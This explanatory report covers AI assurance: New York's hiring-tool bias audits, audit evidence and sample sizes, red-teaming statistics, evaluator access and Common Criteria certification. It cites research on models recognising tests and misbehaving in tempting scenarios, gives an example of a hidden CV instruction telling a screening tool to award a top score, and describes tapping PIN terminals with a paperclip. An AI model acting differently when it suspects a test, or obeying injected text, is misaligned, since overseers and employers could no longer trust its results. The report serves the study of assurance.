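CDEI arranged assurance techniques by how objectively and certainly people can measure the subject. At one end of the range is impact assessment, which tries to anticipate a system's effects, such as those on equality, human rights and the environment. The Canadian government requires its departments to complete one for automated decision systems. The questionnaire has 48 questions about risk and 33 about how the department will reduce it, and the answers determine the system's impact level. The answers involve a good deal of judgement. An assessor can confirm that a department followed the procedure and took the precautions it listed, but not that it foresaw every harm. An impact evaluation covers similar questions after the system has been in use, when some of its effects can be observed.

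Bias audits and performance tests have more measurable criteria because they count things, though somebody still has to decide what to count. Compliance audits need rules that an auditor can apply. ForHumanity, which writes such rules, wants each one to have a yes-or-no answer, to be measurable and practicable, and to be agreed through an open consensus process. "Did the company publish its pass rates?" qualifies easily, but "Was the remaining risk acceptable?" qualifies only if somebody has already set a limit.

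Formal verification, at the far end, uses mathematics to prove that a system meets an exactly stated requirement. Engineers might prove, for example, that the screening tool's scoring program never reads an applicant's date of birth. Even if the proof is correct, the tool could still mark down older applicants, because the length of a career indicates a person's age. CDEI wrote that nobody can formally guarantee that an AI system's outputs are fair. More precisely, a mathematician may be able to prove that the outputs have a defined statistical property, but not that the property amounts to fairness.

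The techniques also suit different stages. DSIT lists impact assessment as useful from the first plans for a system, formal verification from the design stage, and bias audits only from development onwards.

### What New York City requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* applies to automated tools that employers use to screen candidates for jobs or promotions in the city. Enforcement began in July 2023. If the supermarket chain wanted to use the screening tool to staff shops in New York, it would need a bias audit less than a year old. It would also have to publish a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it on them. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

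The auditor must be independent. She cannot have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and during the audit she cannot work for the employer or the vendor or have a significant financial interest in either. The vendor can arrange one audit for several employers, using data from all of them.

For a tool that selects people, the auditor must calculate a selection rate for each group, which is the share of its applicants who move forward. She then divides each rate by the highest rate to get the impact ratio. She does this by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, such as Black women. The published summary must include the number of applicants in each group, the rates, the ratios, and the number of people she left out because their group was unknown.

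Suppose that 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply to the chain, and that the tool passes 200 of the men and 150 of the women. The selection rates are 0.20 and 0.15, and the impact ratio for women is:

0.15 ÷ 0.20 = 0.75

The city set no pass mark, so the chain can publish the 0.75 and keep using the tool. Applicants keep any existing right to sue for discrimination.

American employers have long compared such figures with a federal guideline, the four-fifths rule. Under this rule, federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, *Auditing the Audits*, 2025). The tool would have had to pass 160 women to reach 0.8. But the federal employment commission has called the rule "merely a rule of thumb", and it is not the legal test for discrimination. The tool in the forklift example made no mistakes and would also score 0.75, so a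 ratio alone cannot show whether a tool discriminates. A low ratio is a reason to find out what caused the gap.

### What a compliant audit can miss

Some of the law's weaknesses are in its criteria and would remain even if every employer complied. The most obvious is that an auditor has to examine only sex, race and ethnicity, so a tool that passes older applicants half as often as younger ones could still have perfect impact ratios. Gerchick and colleagues cite earlier research on the drafting of the rules, which found that industry lobbying helped keep out age, disability and pregnancy.

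For a tool that scores people, the auditor must calculate how many in each group score above the median, the middle score of the whole sample. Employers often set a much higher cutoff. In the example above, the tool passed 350 of 2,000 applicants. Suppose that 510 men and 490 women scored above the median. An auditor who treated the tool as a scoring tool would correctly report a ratio of 0.96 for women, although the ratio among the people who reached a recruiter was 0.75.

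Missing information can matter as much. Of the 116 published audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected, 83% lacked the race or sex of some applicants. The researchers calculated how much these unknown applicants could change each group's selection rate. If a group has *n* known applicants, *s* of whom passed, and *x* applicants are unknown, the group's true rate is between *s*/(*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*). The rate is lowest if all the unknown applicants belonged to the group and failed, and highest if they all belonged to it and passed.

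If 100 applicants to the chain had not stated their sex, the rate for women could be from 150/1,100 to 250/1,100. With the men's rate held at 0.20, the impact ratio would be between 0.68 and 1.14. By this method, 70% of the ratios in the published audits that disclosed how many people were missing could have been below 0.8. The researchers admit that the method's assumption is unlikely to hold. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants resembled the known ones, the share fell to 28%.

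An audit may also use data from outside the employer being audited. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*, a comment on the draft rules, took the law to mean that employers must account for how their tools treat "the actual population of job seekers". The city's final rules let auditors pool data from several employers, and use test data where there are too few real records. Gerchick and colleagues found that one audit used scores from a random number generator and another used test data that gave every group the same selection rate. Only 16% of reports used test data. Pooling is harder to detect, because readers of an employer's audit often cannot tell how much of the data came from that employer.

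Auditors applied even the formula inconsistently. An impact ratio cannot exceed 1 if the auditor divides by the highest rate, but 54% of the audits contained a ratio above 1, generally because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the rules also leave the auditor to decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Lam and colleagues give the example of a tool that lists candidates over several pages, where recruiters mostly contact the people on the first page. Two auditors could reasonably disagree about whether somebody on page four has been "selected".

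As published, 53% of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. This is weaker evidence of bias than it sounds, because a full audit can contain more than twenty ratios, some for tiny groups. In the city's own worked example, the only ratio below 0.8 is 0.789, for Native American women, of whom the tool selected 7 out of 17. With one more selection, the ratio would have been 0.90. Under the rules, an auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This avoids low ratios that arise by chance in very small groups, but it leaves those groups unchecked.

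### Who escapes the law, and who enforces it

In 2024, Lucas Wright and colleagues published *Null Compliance*, a study in which student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. Gerchick and colleagues counted 13 distinct audit reports from the study.

The low numbers do not mean that the other employers broke the law, which is the point of the study's title. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those reached by people. If the chain decided that its recruiters give the score and the application form equal weight, it would need no audit. Employers make this decision themselves and do not have to publish it, so an outsider who finds no report cannot tell whether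 the employer is exempt, breaking the law, or not using such a tool. This is a failure of scope, and a wider definition would bring in more employers, but their audits could still ignore age.

Enforcement has been a separate problem. The city assigned it to its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), the department's head told the City Council that the department had no expertise in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to make up for this. She also said it had received few complaints.

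A December 2025 review by the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, suggests one reason for this. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's summary, the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools, and 75% never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer. If most complaints never reach the department, a small number of complaints is poor evidence that employers are complying.

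The Comptroller also checked the department's review of 32 companies with published audits. The department had found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations. These concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the publication of results. Because the comparison covered only companies that had published audits, it does not show how many others should have published them.

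The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part, and agreed to seek technical advice and review audits more thoroughly. But Timko and Schmidt report that it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without waiting for complaints, or to investigate all the potential violations. Their employer, DCI Consulting, sells these audits and would gain from stricter enforcement, but the refusals they describe suggest weaker enforcement.

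The department has since changed. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), the law firm's November client alert, describes a new commissioner, Sam Levine, with a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division. Algorithmic decision-making is among his early priorities, and the firm advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. The new division could supply some of the technical skill that Mayuga said the department lacked, if Levine assigns it to bias audits.

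### Are narrow criteria a sound start?

Lam and colleagues defend narrow, checkable criteria. They argue that a precise scope makes audits comparable and lets outsiders judge the auditors' work. They also argue that a standard procedure lets auditors check more algorithms consistently, which matters because many organisations rely on dozens or hundreds of them. They all work for BABL AI, a company that sells these audits, so they have an interest in the answer. Later events have given their argument some support, however. The Comptroller's staff could identify potential violations because the rules specify what an audit must contain. Gerchick and colleagues, whose findings are mostly critical, could compare 116 audits only because the city had made employers publish the same few numbers, rather than simply telling them to use fair tools.

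The argument against narrow criteria is that people mistake a limited check for a broad one. When the law took effect, some news outlets reported that companies now had to prove their hiring software was free of racial and gender bias. Vendors and auditors have encouraged the same mistake. One company announced that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases". An audit based entirely on test data came with a dashboard showing every result in green. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even where it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. Critics call this audit-washing, because the audit draws attention away from harms it was supposed to prevent.

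Lam and colleagues share much of this concern. They warn that overly restrictive legal requirements can reduce an audit to a checklist, and criticise the city for requiring employers to disclose ratios but not to act on bias. Their own audits add a risk assessment and the accountability criteria described earlier. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, who also work for a company in this market, list the groups covered, the impact ratios and the reliability of the data among the points that other cities should reconsider. However, deciding whether a risk assessment is adequate takes more judgement than dividing one rate by another, so two auditors applying broader criteria are more likely to disagree.

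Most of these misleading approvals went beyond what the auditor had checked. A narrow report that the impact ratio for women was 0.75 at a named employer over a stated period is not misleading. The supermarket chain goes wrong if it treats a good ratio for sex as approval of the whole tool and stops asking about age bias. Lawmakers can reduce that danger by not relying on the audit alone. According to Cunningham and Witt (2026), Illinois law has since January 2026 required employers to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions, and it also forbids discriminatory uses.

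New York could instead add a pass mark, such as 0.8. The chain would then have to act on its score of 0.75, but it could raise the score by choosing a more favourable period or pooling its data with another employer's. Researchers who study hiring audits call this "discrimination-hacking". The faultless forklift tool would also fail, while a biased tool that scored 0.81 would pass.

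## How much evidence supports a conclusion

An assessor has to check enough cases to know whether a system meets whatever pass mark a regulator or buyer chooses. Suppose the first stage of the screening tool rejects applicants who lack something the job requires, such as a forklift licence. The supermarket chain worries that it also rejects people who hold the licence but describe it in an unusual way. An assessor feeds in applications from 50 licensed drivers, and the tool passes them all. The tool may still have the fault, because a tool that wrongly rejected one licensed driver in 20 would pass this test about 8% of the time.

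### Quantity and quality

How much evidence is sufficient depends partly on how appropriate it is, meaning how relevant and reliable. The US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of listed companies. Under its evidence standard, *AS 1105*, auditors need more evidence where the risk of error is higher, and less corroboration where the evidence is better. But if the software company picked the 50 drivers, adding another 5,000 of its choosing would not make the evidence more reliable.

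Evidence can be plentiful and accurate but irrelevant. *AS 2315*, the PCAOB's standard on sampling, points out that an auditor cannot find missing entries by sampling the entries a company did record. To find unrecorded debts, she might instead work back from later payments. Similarly, an assessor who checked every applicant who reached a recruiter could find unqualified people the tool let through, but not qualified people it rejected. She has to sample from all the applications, including the rejected ones, so the retailers must have kept them.

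The reliability of evidence depends partly on how it reached the assessor. If the retailers send their logs to the software company and the company passes them on, the PCAOB would expect an auditor to find out how the company handled them, and to test either whether the logs were altered or whether the controls against alteration work. Getting the logs directly from the retailers is simpler. The assessor also needs somebody to decide which applicants were qualified. The software company's specialists have an interest in the answer, so she would do better to ask two experienced recruiters who have not seen the tool's results.

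None of this specifies exactly how much evidence she should collect, and accountants' rules are unlikely to start doing so for AI. In August, the IAASB (2026) proposed revisions to its standards on evidence in financial audits. The proposals, open for consultation until 15 December, would update the definition of audit evidence for digital business but deliberately avoid rules for particular technologies.

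### How large an error matters

The amount of evidence needed also depends on how large an error must be to count as material, meaning large enough to change a user's decision. In *AS 2105*, the regulator PCAOB starts from the US Supreme Court's test, under which a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably have thought it "significantly altered the 'total mix' of information". For the screening tool, the chain's head of recruitment is the equivalent of the investor.

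Suppose the assessor would refuse to buy a tool that wrongly rejected 1% or more of qualified applicants. She can then use 1% as her limit, which auditors call a tolerable rate when they test a company's controls. She should set the limit before she sees any results, because she may be tempted to accept 2% once the tool has scored 1.8%. The limit also has to be acceptable given the number of people the tool will assess. If 40,000 qualified people apply to the chain each year, a rate of 1% means 400 wrong rejections.

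The cause of an error can matter as much as its size. The PCAOB tells auditors to ask whether a misstatement came from carelessness, a misunderstanding or fraud, since fraud casts doubt on much else. If the tool rejected one driver because of a corrupted file, the assessor has probably found an isolated fault. But if it rejected him because it does not recognise foreign licences, it will reject everyone else who has a foreign licence, and the overall error rate will not show how badly that group is affected.

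### The audit risk model

Auditors relate the amount of testing to the other safeguards against error with a short formula:

AR = IR × CR × DR

AR is audit risk, the financial auditor's version of engagement risk. PCAOB's *AS 1101* names its three sources: inherent risk (IR), how prone the subject is to material error before anybody checks it; control risk (CR), the risk that the company's own checks miss the error; and detection risk (DR), the risk that the auditor's procedures miss it too. The auditor decides how much audit risk she can accept, assesses the inherent and control risks, and works out how much detection risk that leaves her:

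DR = AR ÷ (IR × CR)

For the screening tool, the assessor might accept an audit risk of 5%. Applicants describe their qualifications in countless ways, so she assumes the worst and sets inherent risk at 100%. The software company tries every new version on a set of old applications before release. She examines this routine, tests it, and judges that it would catch a material fault about half the time, which makes control risk 50%. Then:

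DR = 0.05 ÷ (1.00 × 0.50) = 0.10

She can therefore accept a 10% risk that her own tests will miss the fault. If she had not tested the company's routine, she would have had to set control risk at 100% and could have accepted a detection risk of only 5%. PCAOB's sampling standard also divides detection risk between broad comparisons and detailed tests. If comparing monthly rejection rates would miss the fault only 30% of the time, the detailed tests could miss it 33% of the time, because 0.30 × 0.33 is about 0.10.

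The answer is less exact than it looks, because the inputs are judgements and, as PCAOB warns, the model does not include every factor. The model also assumes that "nonsampling risk" is negligible. This is the risk that the auditor chooses the wrong test, or sees an error without recognising it. Good supervision can reduce that risk in a mature trade like financial audit, but AI assessors often disagree about what a test measures. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), an overview by the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American advocacy group, calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to.

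Multiplying the risks also assumes that the safeguards fail independently. If the company and the assessor test the tool on the same public collection of applications, and it contains no foreign licences, both will miss a fault in how the tool handles them. The assessor's detection risk for that fault is 100%, so the audit risk is 50% rather than 5%.

A buyer with a clean report cares about the chance that a tool the assessor has cleared is faulty, which is higher than 5%. Suppose 100 tools all start with a material fault. The companies' own checks lead them to repair 50, and the assessor catches 45 of the other 50. If she never fails a sound tool, she clears 55 tools, of which five, or about 9%, are faulty.

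### From detection risk to a number of tests

Detection risk can be turned into a number of tests with one piece of algebra. If the tool wrongly rejects a share *p* of qualified applicants, the chance that it passes any one of them is 1 − *p*, and the chance that it passes *n* of them in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The assessor wants a tool that bad to have little chance of a clean run. If she wants confidence *C*, that chance must be no more than 1 − *C*, which gives:

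*n* ≥ ln(1 − *C*) ÷ ln(1 − *p*)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. A detection risk of 10% corresponds to 90% confidence, and 5% to 95% confidence.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tests needed at 90% confidence | Clean tests needed at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 59 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 23,025 | 29,956 |

Testing the company's routine has reduced the assessor's own sample from 299 qualified applicants to 230. Lowering the tolerable rate changes the sample size much more. Ruling out a rate of 0.01% takes about a hundred times as many tests as ruling out 1%. Financial auditors accept higher tolerable rates, so they need fewer tests. The PCAOB gives the example of a sample of 60 items without a deviation, which can support a tolerable rate of 5%.

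Medical statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three. If *n* trials produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3 ÷ *n*. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983) with stressing that observing no events does not justify concluding that the risk is zero.

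The formula counts only qualified applicants. If one applicant in ten is qualified, the assessor must draw about 3,000 applications to find 299 qualified ones, and pay recruiters to judge them all. She also needs a rule for missing records. When auditors testing a control cannot check an item, the PCAOB ordinarily has them count it as a deviation. If she applied the same rule, a qualified applicant whose file the retailer had lost would count as a wrong rejection.

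One such failure in 299 tests raises the 95% upper limit on the failure rate from 1% to about 1.6%, so she can no longer rule out a rate of 1%. To allow for one failure, she would have had to plan 473 tests from the start. If she plans 299 and extends the sample to 473 only after finding a failure, a tool with a true failure rate of 1% has two chances to pass, and will pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

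The same arithmetic applies to safety tests of language models, where failures are rarer. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applied it to eight published collections of test prompts, the largest of which had 2,100. One widely used collection has 520. A model that gives harmful answers 1% of the time would have only a 0.5% chance of giving none across all 520 prompts, so a test with no harmful answers is strong evidence against a rate that high. But a model with a rate of 0.1% would give no harmful answers in 59% of such tests.

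Kaur uses these results to argue against both people who dismiss safety tests as nearly worthless and developers who report only that they saw no harmful output. After 520 clean results, a developer can state that the rate of harmful output on such prompts is probably below 0.57%, or one in 174. Kaur also compares a clean run with a single failure as evidence of whether a model has a given failure rate or half of it. For 520 prompts, the clean run is stronger evidence if the rate in question is above about 0.13%. Below that, the single failure is stronger, so for rare harms one bad result can reasonably outweigh hundreds of good ones.

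### Where the assumptions break

The formula works if the test cases are independent random draws from the cases the system will handle in use, and if the system stays the same. Each of these conditions can fail for AI systems, and a larger sample does not correct the resulting error.

How much a test result supports a conclusion depends partly on how well the tests match actual use. The 299 applications might come from experienced warehouse staff, while the chain mainly hires students, who describe their qualifications differently. The upper limit of 1% would then apply to warehouse staff, and would apply to students only if the assessor had a reason to think that the tool treats both groups alike. Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real queries to chatbots and found that the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled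 the real queries. The comparison covers only ordinary use. The test prompts may be much closer to what real attackers type, as their designers intended, but Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check this.

Test cases are not independent when they are versions of one another. A company can produce 300 applications in an afternoon by having a language model write 25 versions of each of 12 originals. If the tool handles one version correctly, it will probably handle the other 24 correctly. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of cases in each family and ρ measures how alike their results are. With *m* = 25 and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so the 300 applications carry about as much information as 88 independent ones. If the tool makes no errors on them, the 95% upper limit on its error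 rate is roughly 3.3%, compared with 1% for 300 independent applications.

Even what counts as a case can be unclear. Kaur cites Anthropic's documentation for Claude 2, an older model. Anthropic reported that four of 328 prompts had produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. It had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not report how many were harmful. A reader can therefore calculate a failure rate per prompt but not per response, although users receive individual responses.

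The third condition, that the system stays the same, fails whenever the software company releases an update. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes labelling every piece of evidence with the exact configuration tested, an expiry date, and a list of the components on which the result depends. A change to one component would then invalidate only the evidence that depended on that component. The 299 results would still count if the company redesigned the recruiters' screen, but not if it replaced the language model that reads the applications. As Srivastava acknowledges, nobody has yet shown that this scheme improves decisions. It also needs somebody to list the dependencies correctly, and the effects of a new model can be hard to foresee. Between formal tests, the chain would have to rely on monitoring the tool in use.

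Attackers deliberately break the assumption of random sampling. An applicant might hide a line of white text in his CV that instructs the tool to give him the top score. If one applicant in 100,000 tries this today, a random sample will almost certainly miss it. But if the trick works and he posts it online, thousands may use it next month. Past applications are therefore a poor guide to how common an attack will be in future.

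An assessor can hire experts to attack the tool, a practice known as red-teaming, but she has to count their work differently. If an expert tries 100 tricks, adapting each to the result of the last, they count as one attempt. A failed attack is stronger evidence that a tool is acceptable when the experts are better at telling weak tools from acceptable ones. Suppose they would break 90% of weak tools but also report a break in 10% of acceptable ones. Their attacks would fail on 10% of weak tools and 90% of acceptable ones, so a failed attack would be nine times as likely with an acceptable tool as with a weak one. If they instead reported a break in 85% of acceptable tools, it would be only one and a half times as likely. To measure how often experts break weak tools, Kaur recommends a positive control, which means giving them a system with a known weakness and recording how often they find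 it. Kaur writes that developers often build such systems but almost never publish the result.

### When a model recognises a test

Auditors have long known that people may work more carefully while someone watches them, and the PCAOB lists this as a limit on observation as evidence. Some language models pose a similar problem because they can detect signs that a conversation is a test.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models records of real and test conversations and asked which were which. Given one real conversation and one test, the models would rate the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Among each developer's closed models, the newest did best. The researchers asked the models directly, so they measured how well models can recognize a test when asked. They did not measure how often a model notices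 a test unprompted or behaves differently as a result.

The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which Anthropic altered one of its models internally to make it less likely to mention being tested. In some cases, the altered model was more likely to misbehave in scenarios designed to tempt it. By contrast, *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study of 25 models in which only five showed a gap of more than 1% in how readily they complied with requests in different settings. It also cites a study which found that a model's explicit mentions of being tested had little effect on what it did. The problem therefore seems to depend on the model and the test, so an assessor cannot assume that it is present or absent.

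Anthropic left out the full results of one set of extreme scenarios because the model often showed in writing that it recognised them as tests, and the company did not trust its behaviour to be representative, according to an explanation quoted on a software developer's blog (Willison, 2025). *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes training by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a testing organisation, that reduced covert misbehaviour but also made models more aware of their situation. Part of the measured improvement may therefore have come from models recognising the tests.

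If a model behaves well only in tests, 30,000 clean results are no better than 300, because they all share the same bias. An assessor can reduce this risk by making tests harder to tell from real use. For the screening tool, she could mix her test applications in with a retailer's real ones. She can also check whether the model recognises the test, as well as how it behaves. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how the UK's AI Security Institute did this when examining whether models would sabotage safety research. However, a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so a record with no such mention does not prove that the model failed to notice.

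### What access allows

What an assessor can do about these problems depends on what the company lets her see. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), by Stephen Casper and colleagues, makes this argument and distinguishes between access to a model's outputs, access to its internal workings, and access to information about how its developer built and deployed it.

| Access | What the assessor can do with the screening tool | What she still cannot tell |
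|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Submit applications and count the wrong rejections | Why the tool rejected somebody, or whether her test cases were also in its training data |
| The model's internal workings | Look for the signals behind a score, alter them and see whether the score changes | Whether the company's checks work, or how recruiters use the scores |
| Documents, logs and staff | Sample real rejections, compare her test cases with the training data, and test the company's checks | How the model would treat kinds of application that nobody has submitted |

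An assessor with the whole model but no logs has no real rejections to sample, so the rows do not rank access from least to most. Access does affect the risk model. An assessor who has only outputs cannot test the company's routine, so she has to set control risk at 100% and needs 299 clean tests instead of 230.

Research on test recognition has since strengthened the case for internal access. Li and colleagues describe studies in which researchers found signs of test recognition inside openly available models, and others in which changing those signals altered safety-related behaviour. These methods do not rely on the model's own answer about whether it is being tested, which Li and colleagues consider the strongest argument for adding them to their own. However, they note that the methods cannot be used on the leading closed models. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning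 Models* reports only a lower bound for test recognition, partly because its researchers had limited access even to the written reasoning of most of the models they studied.

In Britain, firms that sell AI assurance have told officials that they cannot get the information they need. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) lists this lack of access as one of four barriers to the market, and says assessors may need training data, models, and details of management and governance. Companies may refuse to share these because they want to protect commercial secrets, put delivering the product first, or do not realise that their systems pose risks. Some may also fear sharing too much and making their systems less secure, because nobody has told them clearly what an assessor needs.

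These reasons call for different responses. A company can often protect secrets by letting an assessor work on its premises under a confidentiality agreement, but a company that sees no risk in its product has little reason to agree to any access. The UK government plans to deal with the uncertainty first. It has asked a new consortium to work out what information each type of assurance needs, as a basis for guidelines, and says it will look for ways to put the guidelines into practice later. Guidelines would make a refusal easier to recognise, but they would not oblige the software company to give an assessor access to its files.

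### When testing is not enough

Random testing is impractical for very rare failures, even with full access. Suppose testers want to know whether a harm occurs 1.4 or 0.7 times in 100,000 uses. Kaur calculates that 100,000 tests without that harm would only about double the odds in favour of the lower rate. For anything rarer, Kaur advises developers to rely on other kinds of evidence instead of asking for larger collections of prompts.

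An assessor can sometimes examine every item instead of a sample. The PCAOB allows auditors to do this when they can automate the procedure, and a computer can go through all of a retailer's logs. The assessor would then know the exact rejection rate for every month. She would still need recruiters to judge who was qualified before she could identify which rejections were wrong.

Auditors also test controls, and the most useful ones here work outside the model. Srivastava gives the example of an AI agent that handles refunds, with a separate program that blocks any refund above a set limit, whatever the model writes. An assessor can test that program directly without estimating how often the model would request a refund above the limit. The software company could similarly add a simple program to the screening tool that sends an application to a recruiter whenever the model rejects someone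 who ticked the box for a forklift licence. The assessor would then test whether, over the whole period, the program caught every such case and recruiters read the applications it sent.

Corroboration helps if the second source could not easily be wrong in the same way as the first. In its 2026 documentation for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic cites tests by METR, an outside research organisation, as consistent with one of the company's own risk assessments. How much this adds depends on how far METR's methods and access differed from Anthropic's. In the same document, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", because incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made the company less certain. This change is consistent with Kaur's arithmetic, which suggests that a few observed failures can change a conclusion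 about rare harms.

If the evidence still falls short, the assessor can narrow her conclusion until the evidence supports it. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which sets out a protocol for testing AI evaluators, does this for an evaluator that raised no false alarms on 20 components. It reports an upper limit of 13.9% on the false alarm rate, below the 20% it had set in advance as tolerable, and restricts the result to components sampled in the same way. It expressly does not conclude that the evaluator never raises false alarms.

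After 299 tests without a wrongful rejection, an assessor of the screening tool could write: "We drew a random sample of 299 people who met the published requirements for warehouse jobs at three retailers between January and June 2026. Version 4.2 rejected none of them. We conclude with 95% confidence that it wrongly rejected fewer than 1% of such applicants. We did not test other kinds of job, later versions, or applications written to deceive the tool."

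## Security evaluation and reports on controls

The assessor of the screening tool could not vouch for how it handles applications written to deceive it. Computer security specialists routinely deal with deliberate attackers, and AI assessors have copied the two main ways the security field reassures buyers. A laboratory can examine a product and state how thorough the examination was, or an accountant can report on the controls of the company that runs a service.

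### The Orange Book's classes

The US Department of Defense's Orange Book sorted computer systems into seven classes, from D, for systems that met none of the higher standards, up through C1, C2, B1, B2, B3 and A1. In a C2 system, people logged in individually, the machine recorded what they did, and the owner of a file decided who else could open it. From B1 upwards, the machine also labelled information by its sensitivity and enforced the labels, so a user could not share a secret file with a colleague who lacked clearance. The developer of a B2 system had to search for covert channels, which are indirect ways of leaking information, such as making the processor busy and idle in a coded pattern. In a B3 system, the part that enforced security had to be small enough for evaluators to analyse thoroughly.

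A1 required the same features as B3, but the developer also had to specify the design in mathematical language and show that it was consistent with the security policy. Two systems could therefore offer users the same features and belong to different classes, because evaluators had better grounds for trusting one of them.

Lower down the scale, each step up required both more features and more assurance. This suited military computers but not simpler products. A device that only encrypts a telephone line, for example, has no files to label, so it did not fit the higher classes however well it was built. In 1991 four European governments published the ITSEC criteria, which graded assurance separately from features. North American and European governments then merged their schemes into the Common Criteria, which became the international standard ISO/IEC 15408 in 1999. One part of the standard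 catalogues security functions, and another lists the evidence that a developer and an evaluator must produce to show that the functions work.

### How a Common Criteria evaluation works

Suppose a group of retailers wants to set security requirements for tools that store job applications. They would write a protection profile, which describes a type of product, the threats it faces, the conditions it will work in, the functions it needs and the evidence the retailers want. They might require the tool to hide applicants' records from everyone except authorised recruiters, and to log each time someone opens a record.

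The software company would then write a security target for version 4.2 of its screening tool, specifying which parts of the product it is submitting and what it claims about them. It may claim to meet the retailers' profile, but it can also write a target without any profile. Next, the company hires a licensed laboratory, which studies the documents, repeats some of the company's tests and tries to break in. Finally, a certifying body, often a government agency, reviews the laboratory's work and issues a certificate if it is satisfied.

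The standard offers seven ready-made packages of evidence, called evaluation assurance levels (EALs).

| Level | Official name | What the evaluator does, in addition to the level below |
|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Functionally tested | Tests the product against a description of its functions and looks for publicly known weaknesses |
| EAL2 | Structurally tested | Studies an outline of the design and the developer's own test results |
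| EAL3 | Methodically tested and checked | Requires more complete testing and checks how the developer protects the product while building it |
| EAL4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed | Studies the detailed design and a sample of the source code |
| EAL5 | Semiformally designed and tested | Studies a design written in a structured notation and tries attacks that take moderate skill and resources |
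| EAL6 | Semiformally verified design and tested | Requires a more rigorous design and tries attacks that take high skill and resources |
| EAL7 | Formally verified design and tested | Checks a mathematical specification of the design and the proofs about it |

An assurance level describes how thoroughly evaluators checked a product against the requirements in its security target. Microsoft's Windows 2000 received an EAL4 certificate in 2002, but the protection profile behind it assumed that users were well managed and not hostile. It did not cover the attackers a buyer would face after connecting the system to the internet. The American scheme has since stopped certifying products by level, partly because a level alone gives so little information. It now requires products to meet a profile with tests written for that type of product.

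### What a certificate can miss

The UK government's 2025 roadmap cites a 2021 survey in which Common Criteria certification took six months to a year on average, and many firms opted out because of the cost. The government worried that similar certificates for AI assurance processes would shut out smaller firms and make it harder for assessors to change their methods as people in the field learn more.

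A certificate also applies to one version in one configuration. The US government evaluated Windows NT 3.5 on a machine with no network connection before giving it a C2 rating under the Orange Book in 1995. A vendor can usually keep a certificate through minor changes by showing that they do not affect security. Replacing the language model inside the screening tool would not be a minor change, and a company that did so every three months would have replaced it at least twice before a laboratory finished its evaluation.

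Evaluators may also miss something that an attacker finds. Saar Drimer, Steven Murdoch and Ross Anderson of the University of Cambridge showed this in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2008), a study of the terminals where shoppers insert a bank card and type their PIN. They examined two models widely used in Britain, the Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme. Visa had approved both, and the British banks' trade association described terminals of this kind as "evaluated" under the Common Criteria.

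Both terminals contained sensors that would erase their secret keys if somebody opened the case, but the researchers reached the line that carries data between the terminal and the card without opening it. In the Ingenico, they pushed a bent paperclip through a compartment at the back until it touched the line, and in the Dione they used a needle. Many British cards at the time received the PIN over that line unencrypted, so a small recorder could capture the PIN along with enough card details to make a magnetic-stripe copy.

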